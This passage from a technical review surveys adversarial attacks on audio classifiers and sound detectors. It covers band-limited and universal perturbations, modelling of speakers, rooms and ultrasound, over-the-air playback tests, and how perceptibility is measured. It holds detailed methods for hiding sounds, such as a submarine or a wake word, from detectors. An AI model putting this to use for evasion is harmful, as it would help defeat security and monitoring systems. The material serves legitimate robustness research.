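*Adaptive Compression and Targeted Perturbation* (October 2026) reports something similar for synthetic speech. The paper places the traces of speech generators mainly between 4 and 8 kHz, but its attack altered only the mel rows for 0 to 4 kHz. This raised the baseline detector's equal error rate (the error rate at the threshold where misses and false alarms are equally common) from 1.19% to 22.10%. An attack on all rows raised it to only 11.42%, but with a smaller cap on the change to each pixel (0.002 instead of 0.005), so the comparison doesn't show whether the lower band is weaker or stronger. The lower band also contains about three quarters of the rows, because mel bands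 are narrow at low frequencies.

### The Universal Fourier Attack

Restricting the spectrum can also make an attack harder to filter out. In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the US tried to make a single sound that an attacker could play on a loop in the background, whatever people said and whenever the recording began. To help the sound survive filtering, they kept its spectrum close to that of the recordings it would disturb.

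They attacked two classifiers. One sorted one-second recordings of spoken commands, such as "stop" and "go", into ten words. The other identified which of 20 household devices, including a table fan and an alarm clock, had produced a tenth of a second of electrical noise. Both were 18-layer networks first trained on photographs and then retrained on spectrograms. The spectrograms held the real and imaginary parts of the STFT rather than decibel values, so faint frequencies didn't get the extra influence that a logarithm would give them.

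The attack minimises the negative cross-entropy plus a penalty on the spectrum. For a recording x and the universal perturbation v, the penalty in the first 80% of training is

Σ max(0, |FFT(x + v)| − 2|FFT(x)|)

where FFT is the Fourier transform of the whole clip and the sum runs over frequencies and recordings. The penalty is zero as long as the perturbation doesn't more than double the strength of any frequency. In the last 20% of training, a stricter penalty measures the excess in decibels:

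Σ max(0, 20 log₁₀(|FFT(x + v)| / (2|FFT(x)|)))

The two penalties treat faint frequencies differently. If the perturbation raises a coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1, the looser penalty is 0.08 and the stricter one is 14 dB. If it raises a coefficient from 10 to 20.08, the looser penalty is again 0.08, but the stricter one is 0.03 dB. The second phase therefore pushes the perturbation out of frequencies where the recordings are nearly silent, although neither penalty strictly limits it to a band.

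To make the timing irrelevant, the training shifts the perturbation by a random time t at every step:

v̂(k) ← v̂(k) · e^(2πi·k·t/T)

where T is the length of the clip. This moves the end of the perturbation round to its beginning, as a loop does, and changes the phases but not the magnitudes.

Coda and colleagues tested the shifts at an SNR of 10 dB. On spoken commands, the attack reversed about 30% to 37% of correct decisions, regardless of where in the loop the recording began. A version trained without random shifts reversed 35% when the timing matched and less than 15% otherwise. Against a second network with the same design and training data but unknown weights, the attack trained with shifts succeeded 15% to 20% of the time. Coda and colleagues call this a black-box test, although their attacker knows more than the term usually implies. On electrical noise, the attack succeeded 70%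 to 73% of the time at every shift against both networks.

Loudness mattered much more for speech. Against the network it was trained on, the attack reversed more than 20% of decisions about spoken commands at every SNR below 14 dB. Against the second network, the rate reached 20% up to an SNR of 10 dB. On electrical noise, the rate stayed at 35% or more at every SNR tested. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step computed separately for each recording, did better, especially when the perturbation was quiet. This is expected, because a universal perturbation has to work on recordings it was never fitted to.

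For the filtering test, Coda and colleagues retrained the classifier on recordings without frequencies above a cutoff, and applied the same filter to the attacked recordings. They compared four perturbations:

- the full attack with its spectrum penalties
- the same attack without them
- an ordinary universal perturbation
- FGSM

The researchers set the loudness of each of the four attacks separately, so that all four reversed about 40% of decisions on spoken commands at a cutoff of 8 kHz, which removes no frequencies. At lower cutoffs, the penalised attack still reversed at least 32% of decisions, while the other three fell below 20% at cutoffs of 500 Hz or less. On electrical noise, the penalised attack averaged 82% across all cutoffs, while the ordinary universal perturbation and FGSM fell from 70% to below 40%.

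Matching the success rates was a sensible way to isolate the effect of the filter, but it left the perturbations unequal in loudness. The penalised attack was weaker at a given SNR, at least compared with FGSM, so it probably had to be louder to reach 40%. Extra low-frequency energy may therefore explain some of its durability. The attacks also did not account for the filter. An attacker who expected a 500 Hz cutoff could include it in the optimisation, which would then keep even the unpenalised perturbation below 500 Hz. The filter also removes most of the consonants from speech, which is a drawback for the defender.

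In another test, Coda and colleagues evaluated a defence that compares the classifier's output before and after a small change to the recording, such as MP3 compression or added noise, and flags recordings where the output changes a lot. They measured how well this separates attacked recordings from clean ones on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At an SNR of 10 dB, the average score on spoken commands across four kinds of change was 0.57 for the penalised attack, 0.72 for FGSM and 0.83 for the ordinary universal perturbation. But the penalised attack fails on roughly two recordings in three at that SNR, and a recording that the attack has hardly affected is difficult to flag.

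The last experiment shows the cost of the stricter penalty. Coda and colleagues added the perturbations made for the command classifier to recordings for Deep Speech, a speech recogniser they had not used in the optimisation, at an SNR of 5 dB:

| Perturbation | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| Looser penalty only | 73.6% |
| FGSM | 62.0% |
| Ordinary universal perturbation | 58.7% |
| Looser penalty, then stricter penalty | 50.5% |
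| Gaussian noise | 48.3% |

The full attack succeeded only about two percentage points more often than random noise, a difference that means little because its success rate varied by 6.5 points between training runs. Skipping the second phase raised success by 23 points. The stricter penalty removed the frequencies where speech is nearly silent, which were evidently useful for fooling a new network. The version with only the looser penalty might keep most of the durability under the low-pass filter with a much smaller loss of success, but the filtering test didn't include it.

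### Which frequencies matter most

For a small perturbation, the gradient shows what a band costs. Let g be the gradient of the detector's score with respect to the samples, and g_B its projection onto the band. At a fixed energy, the largest possible change in the score is proportional to the length of g without a band limit and to the length of g_B with one. To change the score as much from inside the band, the perturbation has to be louder by

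10 log₁₀(‖g‖²/‖g_B‖²) decibels

To have the same effect as an unrestricted perturbation, one restricted to the band must be 6 dB stronger if the band holds a quarter of the gradient's energy, and 20 dB stronger if it holds a hundredth.

If the gradient were spread evenly over all directions, the constraint in the underwater simulation would reduce the perturbation's effect by at most 0.7 dB, and a true band from 100 to 1,000 Hz would reduce it by about 5 dB. The 5 dB figure is probably too low, because a log spectrogram concentrates gradients in quiet cells. The simulated spectrograms are nearly silent in their upper part, and an interferer limited to 1,000 Hz could not reach most of those quiet cells.

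Several studies of speech suggest that high frequencies, where speech is faint, are the most useful to an attacker. In *Learning to fool the speaker recognition* (2020), an attack with no band limit spread its perturbations over the whole range, but put the most energy between 7 and 8 kHz. Zhang and colleagues found in 2025 that attacks on higher frequency ranges did more damage to RawNet3, a detector of synthetic speech, than attacks on lower ones with the same cap on each STFT magnitude. RawNet3 takes in the raw waveform, but its first step converts the waveform into a time-frequency representation, so it may share a log spectrogram's sensitivity to faint frequencies. When Zhang and colleagues removed low frequencies from unaltered recordings, accuracy held up until the filter's cutoff reached about 4 kHz for real speech and 6 kHz for synthetic speech, so the detector was relying on the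 high frequencies where it was most vulnerable.

A waveform attack at an SNR of 58.4 dB reduced the share of synthetic recordings that RawNet3 caught from 76% to 3.5%. Attacks on STFT magnitudes, at 68.7 dB, reduced it to 8.3% on average over four frequency ranges, the narrowest of which was 6 to 8 kHz. The same attacks were much less likely to make RawNet3 mistake real speech for synthetic, so hiding a synthetic recording was easier than causing a false alarm. Ntalampiras found the opposite for gunshots and car crashes.

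Low frequencies mattered most in an older experiment on general sounds. Li, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Audio-Visual Event Recognition through the lens of Adversary*, attacked a network that tags ten-second clips with any of 527 kinds of sound. Its input had 64 mel rows. They computed universal perturbations for different groups of rows, with the same limit on the total size of the change, and measured mean average precision, which is 1 for a perfect tagger:

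| Rows the attack could change | Precision at limit 0.1 | Precision at limit 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.392 | 0.392 |
| All 64 | 0.262 | 0.104 |
| Lowest 20 | 0.192 | 0.077 |
| Middle 20 | 0.223 | 0.084 |
| Highest 24 | 0.266 | 0.121 |

The attack on the lowest 20 rows did more damage than the attack on all 64. An attacker who may change every row can choose to change only the lowest 20, so the unrestricted search must have stopped well short of the best perturbation. The procedure Li and colleagues describe takes only 10 steps at the smaller limit and 30 at the larger one. Restricting the rows may have helped by keeping a short search away from less useful directions.

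Their limit also applied to the mel features, not to sound energy. If the low-frequency rows of a recording are 30 dB louder than the high ones, changing the low rows by a given number of decibels takes 30 dB more added sound than changing the high rows by the same amount. An attacker with a speaker might therefore do better at high frequencies, which would reverse the ranking.

On other kinds of signal, an attack can work without a large part of the spectrum. In *Towards Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks for Time Series Classification*, Gu, Zhong and colleagues (2025) deleted the lowest quarter of the frequencies from every step of their attack and rescaled the rest to restore its energy. They did this to make the perturbation harder to see on a graph, not to suit a loudspeaker. On recordings of heartbeats, the attack succeeded 82.60% of the time with the deletion and 82.46% without it.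 They didn't repeat the comparison on their speech sounds.

The narrowest band in the recent literature is a single frequency. Kelly and Chockler (2026), in *I Guess That's Why They Call it the Blues*, tested eight networks that recognise musical genres or the emotion in a singer's voice. Using only a network's outputs, they found which of a clip's Fourier coefficients (about 240,000 for 30 seconds of music) the network needed for its decision, then changed the amplitude of as few of those as possible.

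According to their abstract, changing one coefficient changes the decision 58% of the time. The results for individual networks suggest that this is too high as a general figure. It matches the figure for one genre network, and appears to be the share of successful attacks on that network that needed only one coefficient, not the share of all recordings. If so, because attacks on that network succeeded for 79% of recordings, changing one coefficient was enough for about 46% of them overall. The same calculation gives between 9% and 78% for the eight networks.

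That is still striking for a change confined to a band a thirtieth of a hertz wide, but it doesn't show that a speaker could achieve it by playing a tone. Kelly and Chockler note that their altered signals often fail once saved as ordinary WAV files, because rounding the samples to integers erases the change. A microphone's own noise would probably also mask a change that small.

### When a band is worth its cost

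Limiting the perturbation to a frequency band makes the attack only slightly harder when the detector is about as sensitive inside the band as outside it. The attack becomes much harder if the band excludes the frequencies the detector depends on or the quiet cells of a log spectrogram. The limit helps the attack only if something would otherwise remove the excluded frequencies.

An attacker who knows exactly what a filter or a speaker removes hardly needs an explicit band. If they include the filter in the optimisation and limit the perturbation's energy, the optimiser will abandon frequencies that never reach the detector, because energy there has no effect. An explicit band is more useful as protection against a filter the attacker can't predict. The penalised attack of Coda and colleagues had this protection, but it made the attack less effective against a new network.

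*MUTE* (2026), which perturbs voice recordings to stop others from using them to animate talking faces, also tests whether its perturbation survives attempts to remove it. The perturbation is concentrated between 80 and 7,600 Hz. Four removal methods worked no better when an adversary aimed them at that band than when they covered the full range. The paper concludes that knowing the band gives the adversary no meaningful advantage. But the band covers 94% of the range below 8 kHz, so aiming at it changes very little, and the test can't show whether a perturbation confined to a narrow band would survive as well.

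Nobody seems to have directly measured how much restricting a perturbation to a frequency band weakens it against a sound detector. An experimenter could test this on one present-or-absent detector by computing perturbations for bands of different widths and positions. The perturbations should all have the same energy at the microphone rather than at the speaker, because speakers and rooms weaken some frequencies more than others. The energy limit should be low enough for many attacks to fail, because success rates near 100% would hide any difference between bands.

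The experimenter would also need to check the optimiser. If a narrow band beats a wider one that contains it, as in the experiment by Li and colleagues, the optimiser has not found the best solution in the wider band, and the experimenter should run it for longer or start it from the narrow band's solution. Each band would also need its own random-noise control. Repeating the tests with a filter in front of the detector, once with attacks that allow for the filter and once with attacks that don't, would show how much an attacker gains by restricting the band. The experimenter should report results for hiding the target separately from results for causing false alarms, because a band that contains few of the target's own frequencies might be adequate for hiding the target but useless for imitating it.

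## From the speaker to the microphone

The speaker, the surroundings and the microphone all change an attacker's signal before it reaches the detector. Attacks that ignore these changes fail quickly. In *Metamorph* (2020), Chen, Shangguan and colleagues played files made with Carlini and Wagner's 2018 attack on speech recognition. Even at half a metre in a chamber without echoes, every transcript contained wrong characters. At 8 metres in an office, the attack never succeeded.

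### The emittable set

A speaker turns an electrical signal v into sound. If N(v) is the sound and V is the largest signal the amplifier can deliver, the emittable set is

E = { N(v) : |v(m)| ≤ V for every sample m }

The speaker's frequency response and maximum output together limit this set. Suppose a small speaker is 20 dB weaker at 200 Hz than at 2,000 Hz. To make both tones equally loud, the attacker has to give the 200 Hz tone ten times the amplitude, which leaves little of V for anything else. The cone also has to travel four times as far to produce the same sound pressure each time the frequency halves.

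Bassett and colleagues roughly approximated this set with a band limit. A closer model would search over the speaker's input v instead of over the sound, first computing the speaker's response to v. The constraint would then be a simple cap on each sample of v, and every candidate sound would be one the speaker can emit.

Li, Qu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Music*, used a related idea against wake-word detection. They optimised the pitch and volume of notes from a simulated guitar, so the search could only produce guitar-like music. Performance still depended on the speaker, and they reported results only for the best of the three they tried.

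### Echoes as a convolution

If the speaker doesn't distort and nothing moves, a single list of numbers describes the whole path. Play one click and record what arrives: first the direct sound, then the echoes. That recording is the impulse response h. Any other signal is a series of clicks of different heights, one per sample, so the microphone receives a sum of scaled and delayed copies of h. This sum is a convolution. For a perturbation δ that starts τ samples late, the microphone records

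s(m) = x(m) + Σⱼ h(j) · δ(m − τ − j)

where x is everything it would have recorded without the attacker, including the target sound and the background noise.

If a microphone receives a direct sound of amplitude 1 and one echo of amplitude 0.5 that has travelled an extra 1.7 metres, the echo arrives 5 milliseconds late. At 200 Hz, 5 milliseconds is a full cycle, so the echo reinforces the direct sound and the combined amplitude is 1.5. At 100 Hz it is half a cycle, so the echo partly cancels the direct sound and the amplitude is 0.5. These peaks and dips, 9.5 dB apart in level, repeat across the spectrum. If the microphone moves so that the extra distance changes by 17 centimetres, the peak at 1,000 Hz becomes a dip, while the response at 100 Hz hardly changes.

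Real rooms produce thousands of echoes. Echoes that arrive within one spectrogram window change the levels of the rows, and later echoes smear the sound into the following columns.

Chen and colleagues measured the equipment and the room separately. In the chamber, they played a rising tone through a good speaker to four phones. Up to 8 kHz, the phones' responses had similar shapes but differed in detail. Between 2 and 4 kHz, for example, one phone's response varied by 6 dB and another's by 3 dB. They then repeated the measurement in an office, a corridor and a home. At half a metre, the direct sound dominated and the three responses looked alike. At 8 metres in the office and the corridor, the echoes were closer in strength to the direct sound, and the responses were much more uneven and no longer alike. An attacker can therefore guess the path reasonably well at short range, but not across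 a large room.

Without echoes, sound weakens by 6 dB each time the distance from its source doubles. Chen and colleagues found that this loss by itself did no harm, because the speech recogniser adjusts every recording to a standard level. But their speaker played the original recording and the perturbation together, so both weakened equally. When the target is a live sound, the balance between it and the perturbation depends on where each source is. A speaker 1 metre from the microphone has a 34 dB advantage over an equally loud bird 50 metres away, but loses it if the bird lands beside the microphone.

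### Where new frequencies come from

A fixed linear path can change the strength and phase of a frequency but cannot create one. To see why, put a steady wave e^(iωm) into the convolution:

Σⱼ h(j) · e^(iω(m − j)) = H(ω) · e^(iωm), where H(ω) = Σⱼ h(j) · e^(−iωj)

A wave of frequency ω comes out as the same wave multiplied by the complex number H(ω). A frequency missing from the perturbation is therefore also missing at the microphone, in any room. A perturbation confined to an allowed band stays in that band, apart from the blurring that the detector's short windows cause.

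This rule fails when the speaker or microphone moves, because h changes while the sound is playing. A source that approaches at speed v shifts a frequency f to f/(1 − v/c), where c is the speed of sound. At a walking pace of 1.5 metres per second, 4,000 Hz becomes about 4,018 Hz, a shift of less than half a row in a spectrogram with rows 40 Hz apart. At 20 metres per second, it becomes about 4,250 Hz, a shift of six rows. The small shift at walking pace may explain why walking did little harm in Chen and colleagues' tests. They carried the receiving phone towards and away from the speaker at up to 1.5 metres per second, and the stronger version of their attack still succeeded nearly every time. Tests at that speed are weak evidence about fast vehicles or aircraft.

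Distortion adds frequencies that were not in the original signal, which no impulse response can represent. If a speaker's output contains a small amount of the signal squared, tones at 1,000 and 1,300 Hz also produce faint tones at 300, 2,000, 2,300 and 2,600 Hz. Turning the speaker up by 10 dB raises these extra tones by 20 dB, so they matter most when the attacker needs the most volume.

### Ultrasound and the microphone's own distortion

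An ultrasonic transducer emits sound above the range of human hearing. This sound can still affect a detector that analyses frequencies below 8 kHz, because real microphones and their amplifiers distort slightly, and the distortion can bring a signal back into the audible band. If the microphone behaved linearly, a filter would remove the ultrasound, which is why Chen and colleagues rejected high-frequency perturbations from an ordinary speaker.

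Let the transducer emit a tone at an ultrasonic frequency F whose strength follows a slower signal q(t):

p(t) = (1 + q(t)) · cos(2πFt)

If the microphone's output is a₁p + a₂p², the squared part contains (1 + q)² · cos²(2πFt), and cos² equals one half plus a tone at twice the frequency. A filter removes everything near F and 2F, as well as the constant. What remains is

a₂ · (q + q²/2)

The recording now contains q, a sound in the audible band that nobody in the room heard, and a distorted copy of it. For this kind of source, knowing the emittable set isn't enough to tell what the detector can receive, because the microphone adds new frequencies.

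The squaring also limits the attack's range. Doubling the distance halves p, which cuts the amplitude of the recovered sound to a quarter, a loss of 12 dB instead of 6. Air also absorbs ultrasound strongly. The factor a₂ varies between microphones, and the q² term adds unwanted frequencies.

Li, Qu and colleagues describe *DolphinAttack*, a 2017 demonstration, as early proof that real-world attacks on speech recognition were feasible, but note that it dealt more with hardware than with machine learning. It delivered ordinary spoken commands by ultrasound, whereas an adversarial perturbation may depend on finer details that the distortion from ultrasonic delivery would spoil. None of the playback experiments described below used ultrasound. *Metamorph* uses the word "inaudible" in its subtitle, but its perturbations are in the audible range.

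### Solving the wave equation once

An attacker who knows the path exactly can include it in the optimisation. Bassett and colleagues computed theirs from the wave equation. Their mesh has 11,836 corner points, so over 6,000 time steps the pressure u is a list of about 71 million numbers. In this form, the wave equation is a large set of linear equations:

A u = B f + C g

s = Dᵀ u

The matrix A represents the physics of the water. B and C add the interferer's sound f and the submarine's sound g at their respective positions, and Dᵀ selects the pressure at the detector.

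The obvious method solves for u every time the search tries a new f. That takes nearly 7 seconds, and it produces 71 million numbers when the attacker needs only the 6,000 at the detector. Combining the two equations suggests a shortcut:

s = Dᵀ A⁻¹ (B f + C g)

Working from the right requires a new solution for every f. Working from the left starts with Yᵀ = Dᵀ A⁻¹, which doesn't involve f at all. Bassett and colleagues found Y by solving the adjoint equation, Aᵀ Y = D, once in advance. After that,

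s = Yᵀ B f + Yᵀ C g

and trying a new f takes only a matrix multiplication.

Solving the adjoint equation takes about as much computation as solving the wave equation once, even though D has a column for every time step and each column seems to need its own solution. The water and the detector don't change over time, so a sound emitted one step later arrives one step later and is otherwise identical. Nearly all of Y therefore consists of shifted copies of one solution.

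Since the interferer doesn't move either, YᵀB is just a convolution with the impulse response from the interferer to the detector. For a single fixed position, the researchers could have found this response by simulating one click at the interferer. But Y contains the response from every point in the water to the detector, so an attacker could move the interferer, or compare hundreds of positions for it, without solving the wave equation again, as long as the detector stays where it is.

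The impulse response also carries the gradient back from the detector to the interferer:

∂ℓ/∂f(m) = Σⱼ h(j) · ∂ℓ/∂s(m + j)

Each sample that the interferer emits affects the detector at many later moments, and the sum collects those effects.

The faster method evaluated the objective in 0.05 to 0.10 seconds instead of almost 7, which is 67 to 137 times faster depending on the network. It computed a gradient in 0.11 to 0.15 seconds instead of 13, or 87 to 118 times faster. If each of the 2,329 interfering signals needed 20 gradients, the slower method would take about a week and the faster one less than two hours.

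The speed doesn't make the path more realistic. A moving sea surface or a change in water temperature would change A, and the attacker would then be optimising for conditions that no longer hold.

### Averaging over many paths

An attacker who doesn't know the path can optimise for many plausible ones at once. This is called expectation over transformations. Athalye and colleagues published it in 2018 for images that someone prints and then photographs. For a sound detector, each step of the search draws n impulse responses hᵢ, delays τᵢ and background noises wᵢ at random, and the problem becomes

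maximise (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(D(S(x + hᵢ ∗ δᵢ + wᵢ)), y)

where ∗ means convolution and δᵢ is the perturbation delayed by τᵢ. With new draws at every step, the search approaches an average over all the paths in the collection.

Averaging over paths discourages perturbations that work on only one of them. Suppose two rooms deliver a 1,000 Hz tone half a cycle apart. A perturbation that cancels part of the target in one room reinforces it in the other, so the two gradients oppose each other. Unknown timing has the same effect. Averaging therefore shifts the search from cancellation to filling quiet spectrogram cells, which works at any phase.

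Yakura and Sakuma (2018), in *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack*, hid a phrase in music to attack a speech recogniser. They optimised the attack with a band-pass filter, random noise and 615 impulse responses from public collections, and tested how much each contributed. With all three, the attack worked for the phrase "hello world" at SNRs of 9.3 and 11.8 dB in two different pieces of music. Without the impulse responses, it worked only at −4.2 and −3.8 dB, with the perturbation louder than the music. Modelling the echoes therefore made the perturbation about 14 to 16 dB quieter. Every other incomplete combination failed, including the one without the filter. The impulse responses probably captured little about the limits of their small speaker, so the filter had to account for those limits.

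A collection of impulse responses can also be too narrow. Chen and colleagues started with 370 responses, recorded at distances of up to 3 metres. The perturbations worked almost perfectly up to 1 metre from the speaker. At 2 metres only about 60% succeeded, and beyond that none did. The search had apparently overfitted to the recorded rooms and devices.

To fix this, they added a second network that predicts which of 21 environments the altered sound passed through. The attack's loss is lower when the prediction is wrong, so the search removes traces of particular rooms from the perturbation. Another term in the loss favours perturbations whose transcript stays stable when a little noise is added. With these changes, the attack always succeeded at distances up to 5 metres, 90% of the time at 6 metres and 50% at 8 metres.

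Recent attacks on speech systems use a similar approach. *Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025), which is meant to protect conversations from automatic transcription, also averages over 615 measured responses. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities in Speech Translation Systems through Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) adds a random stretch of human speech at each step and applies a random impulse response at some steps. *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* describes an attack that replaces the formula with a network trained to simulate playback and re-recording. In principle, such a network can learn a speaker's distortion, which a convolution can't represent.

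### What happened when researchers played the sounds

The main playback experiments differ in what they attacked and in what came out of the speaker:

| Experiment | Target | What the speaker played | Distance | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yakura and Sakuma, 2018 | Speech recogniser | Music with the perturbation mixed in | 0.5 m | 10 plays per version | All 10 plays produced the chosen phrase, at SNRs of 0.2 to 13.4 dB |
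| Li, Qu and colleagues, 2019 | Wake-word detector | Adversarial music, beside a live voice | 1.4 to 2.3 m | 100 spoken wake words | F1 score fell from 92.5% to 11.0% |
| Chen and colleagues, 2020 | Speech recogniser | Speech or music with the perturbation mixed in | Up to 8 m | 100 plays per file at each of 29 positions | Chosen sentence in 90% of plays at 6 m |
| Liao and colleagues, 2026 | Speech recogniser | Regenerated speech | Not stated | 100 utterances | Word error rate of 78.23%, against 7.45% for normal speech |

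Only the wake-word detector decides whether a sound is present. In the other three experiments, the speaker played a finished file that contained both the original sound and the attacker's changes, so the attacker didn't have to match the timing or loudness of a live sound, and the same echoes affected both. Someone who wants to hide a real bird or engine doesn't have these advantages.

In another respect, two of the speech experiments were harder than fooling a binary detector. Yakura and Sakuma, like Chen and colleagues, counted a play as a success only if the recogniser produced the entire chosen phrase with every letter correct. At 4 metres, the first version of *Metamorph* never produced a complete sentence, though it still got more than half of the characters right. An attack on a binary detector only has to change one decision. But random noise may well push a binary score across the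 threshold, while it will practically never make a recogniser write "open the door", so a control with ordinary sound matters more for binary detectors.

### Music against a wake-word detector

Li, Qu and colleagues included such a control. They had no access to the commercial detector's weights, so they built an imitation from published descriptions and optimised the music against it with simulated room echoes. They then played the music near the real device while two people spoke the wake word. Music optimised without the echoes did not work.

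With the optimised music playing 2.3 metres from the device and as loud as the speech, the device responded to 14 of 90 wake words. It responded to 89 of 90 with real guitar music at the same level, 89 with random music from the simulated guitar, and 86 with random single notes. Optimisation clearly made the difference, because the random music came from the same simulated instrument.

The headline figure, an F1 score, is less clear. It combines recall, the share of wake words that the device detects, with precision, the share of its detections that are real. Under attack, recall fell from 92% to 10% and precision from 93% to 11%. If the device detected 10 of 100 wake words, a precision of 11% means that it made about 80 false detections. That contradicts Li, Qu and colleagues' statement that false positives were relatively uncommon. The recall figure measures how well the attack hid wake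 words, and it agrees with the counts from the individual positions.

Those counts come from 108 combinations of position and loudness, with ten wake words each. The attack worked best with the music close to the device and the person far away. At the nearest position, 1.4 metres, the device responded to none of 180 wake words at the two highest volumes. Across all positions, it responded to an average of 7% of wake words when the music was as loud as the speech, and 40% when the music was 30 dB quieter. The 40% is surprisingly low, given how little ordinary music disturbed the device at full volume. The paper doesn't report where the researchers held the sound meter, so the levels at the device may have differed from those reported.

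The music's timing also mattered. It blocked all 90 attempts when it began a second before the wake word, and 86 when it played in a continuous loop. It blocked none when it began a second after the wake word, presumably because the device had already responded. In the main test at the same distance and volume, the music had blocked 76 of 90, so results varied noticeably between runs.

A wake word is an easier target than most sounds that detectors are built to detect. It is always the same word, it lasts less than a second, and the attacker can practise on recordings of it. The noise of a ship or a drone lasts longer and changes. Still, the experiment shows that a perturbation computed on an imitation of a commercial detector can pass through a real room, combine with a live sound that was not used to compute it, and reverse the real detector's decisions. That was a strong result in 2019,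 and it remains the closest match to the problem of hiding a sound from a binary detector.

### A short sound with unknown timing

Looping the music is one way to deal with unknown timing. In *AdvPulse*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2020) instead optimised a single sound of about half a second to work wherever it falls in a person's speech. While optimising it, they varied the delay and the recordings, and modelled the loudspeaker, microphone, echoes and noise. They also made the sound resemble something ordinary, such as birdsong or a car horn.

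The attacks targeted two networks, one that identifies who is speaking and one that recognises short commands. The adversarial sound produced the attacker's chosen answer in 89.6% of cases indoors and 76.0% inside vehicles with engine and road noise. Both networks choose from a list of labels, so neither is a present-or-absent detector. The command recogniser is fairly similar to one because both assign a label to a short clip. However, its training set contains clear speech from nearby, while many sound detectors have to find faint sources far away.

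*AdvPulse* is more relevant to causing false alarms than to hiding a target, because the attacker would have to keep repeating the sound to hide a target that makes noise continuously.

### How far the speech results reach

Yakura and Sakuma's perfect scores call for some caution. For each combination of music and phrase, they played 500 successive versions of the file ten times each, which took more than 18 hours, and reported the quietest version that worked every time through both a speaker and a radio broadcast. A version with a true success rate of 80% has an 11% chance of working ten times out of ten, and about a 1% chance of doing so on both routes. With hundreds of versions to choose from, one or two of the reported versions may have passed by chance. They also report the quietest versions that worked at least half of the time, which were up to 6 dB quieter than those that worked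 every time.

Chen and colleagues tested far more positions, including many without a clear line from speaker to phone. At 11 of 20 such positions, the stronger version of their attack produced the complete sentence more than 85% of the time. It did much worse in one corner of the office, where walls, tables and monitors caused heavy echoes.

The attack's success also depended on the microphone. A second version, which gives up some reliability for better sound quality, nearly always succeeded at 3 metres with two expensive phones but only half the time with the cheapest of the four, even though the perturbation was the same. A success rate measured with one microphone may therefore be a poor guide to the rate with another, even in the same room.

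In June 2026, Liao and colleagues played the output of their feature-vocoder attack through a loudspeaker indoors and recorded it on smartphones. Three people had spoken the 100 original sentences. The control rules out playback as the cause of the errors, since unaltered speech had an error rate of only 7.45% through the same loudspeaker and phones. The vocoder is also an unlikely cause, because speech passed through it without the attack had an error rate of 6.6% in a test on files.

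The attack had produced a 75% error rate on files, though with other recordings, so playback seems to have weakened it very little. Perhaps this is because the attack changes the speech sounds themselves, which are loud, instead of adding faint noise that a room can mask. Liao and colleagues call the experiment preliminary and leave tests of different rooms, distances and volumes for later work.

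### Playback tests with everyday sounds

Torp and colleagues ran what seems to be the only playback test on environmental sounds published in 2025 or 2026. They placed the microphone 46 centimetres directly in front of the speaker, first on the noisy street in Hollywood and then inside a parked car with the engine off. They recorded with a professional microphone and with the phone, after switching off the phone's audio processing. The optimisation did not model the street, the car or the equipment.

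Torp and colleagues tested two attacks. One adds a perturbation to an existing recording, at an average SNR of about 28 to 32 dB. The other generates a new recording of the same kind of sound, such as a different gunshot. After playback, the perturbations still worked well against the public encoders they were computed for. When the played sounds were recorded by phone and given to a system with an independently trained encoder, the perturbations produced the label the attacker wanted in only 1% to 12% of cases, compared with 18% to 19% for the new recordings.

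These modest rates are hard to interpret. One of the two test collections has 50 classes and the other has ten, so random guessing would match the attacker's label 2% of the time in the first and 10% in the second. If the 12% comes from the ten-class collection, it is barely better than chance. The generated recordings did better, but they replace the original sound, which an attacker can do when playing a gunshot through a speaker but not when trying to hide a real one.

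The short distance also favours the attacker. At 46 centimetres the direct sound is much stronger than the echoes, even inside a car, and the speaker can easily be louder than the street noise. The test shows that perturbations can work at close range despite cheap equipment and background noise, but it doesn't show that they would work across a yard or a field.

Torp and colleagues attacked classifiers that choose among many labels, and the loudspeaker always played a complete recording. In 2025 and 2026, nobody seems to have extended the file-based attacks of Su and colleagues by playing an adversarial sound beside a live source and recording how often a sound event detector misses the live source.

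## How loud the perturbation must be, and who would notice it

Loudness isn't the same as being noticed. A faint hiss in a quiet room may be obvious, while a loud song in a café may attract no attention. Researchers use words like "stealthy" and "imperceptible" for at least four different properties:

| What the attacker wants | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| The perturbation has little energy | Peak amplitude or SNR |
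| People can't hear it | Excess over a masking threshold, or a listening test |
| People hear it but think it ordinary | Share of listeners who call the recording normal |
| Another program doesn't react to it | Share of altered recordings that a second detector flags |

### Where the measures disagree

Peak amplitude and energy can rank two sounds in opposite orders. In one second of audio with 16,000 samples, a one-sample click of amplitude 1 has a peak 100 times higher than a steady hiss that alternates between 0.01 and −0.01, but it has less energy.

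Neither measure is a good predictor of what people hear. *SirenAttack* (2019) quotes a recording industry rule that noise must have an SNR of at least 20 dB to be inaudible. Koerich and colleagues cite that paper for the different and much stronger claim that noise is inaudible whenever the SNR is at least 20 dB.

Vadillo and Santana (2020), in *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, examined a similar convention in speech research, which accepts distortion below −32 dB. Their page of sound samples, which has the same title, includes perturbations at −32 and −35 dB that they describe as easy to hear. They propose another measure, which accounts for where in a recording a perturbation is most noticeable. It gives −13 dB for a sample at −30 dB on the usual scale and −8 dB for the one at −35 dB, so the sample with less distortion on the usual scale has more on theirs. Vadillo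 told the University of the Basque Country that the problem remains open and that different kinds of audio will probably need different measures.

SNR is more useful for comparing perturbations of the same kind. In a small listening study from *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Commercial Speech Platforms with Minimal Information* (2021), more volunteers called the altered speech normal as the SNR rose.

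A sound that people hardly notice can be easy for a program to detect. One attack on speech recognition puts its perturbation between 7 and 8 kHz because human hearing is less sensitive there. Travers, Licollari and colleagues (2021) adapted it to a network that identifies speakers in *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples*, and the network's accuracy fell to 31.3%. Filtering out everything above 7 kHz raised accuracy to 79.3%, and lowering the cutoff to 6.5 kHz raised it to 92%. A defender could also watch for unusual energy between 7 and 8 kHz.

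### The level at the speaker and at the microphone

An experimenter has to report the sound level at both the speaker and the microphone, because the loss between them depends on the distance and the room. The level at the speaker determines whether a device could produce the sound and how loud it is for someone standing nearby, while the level at the microphone determines what the detector receives.

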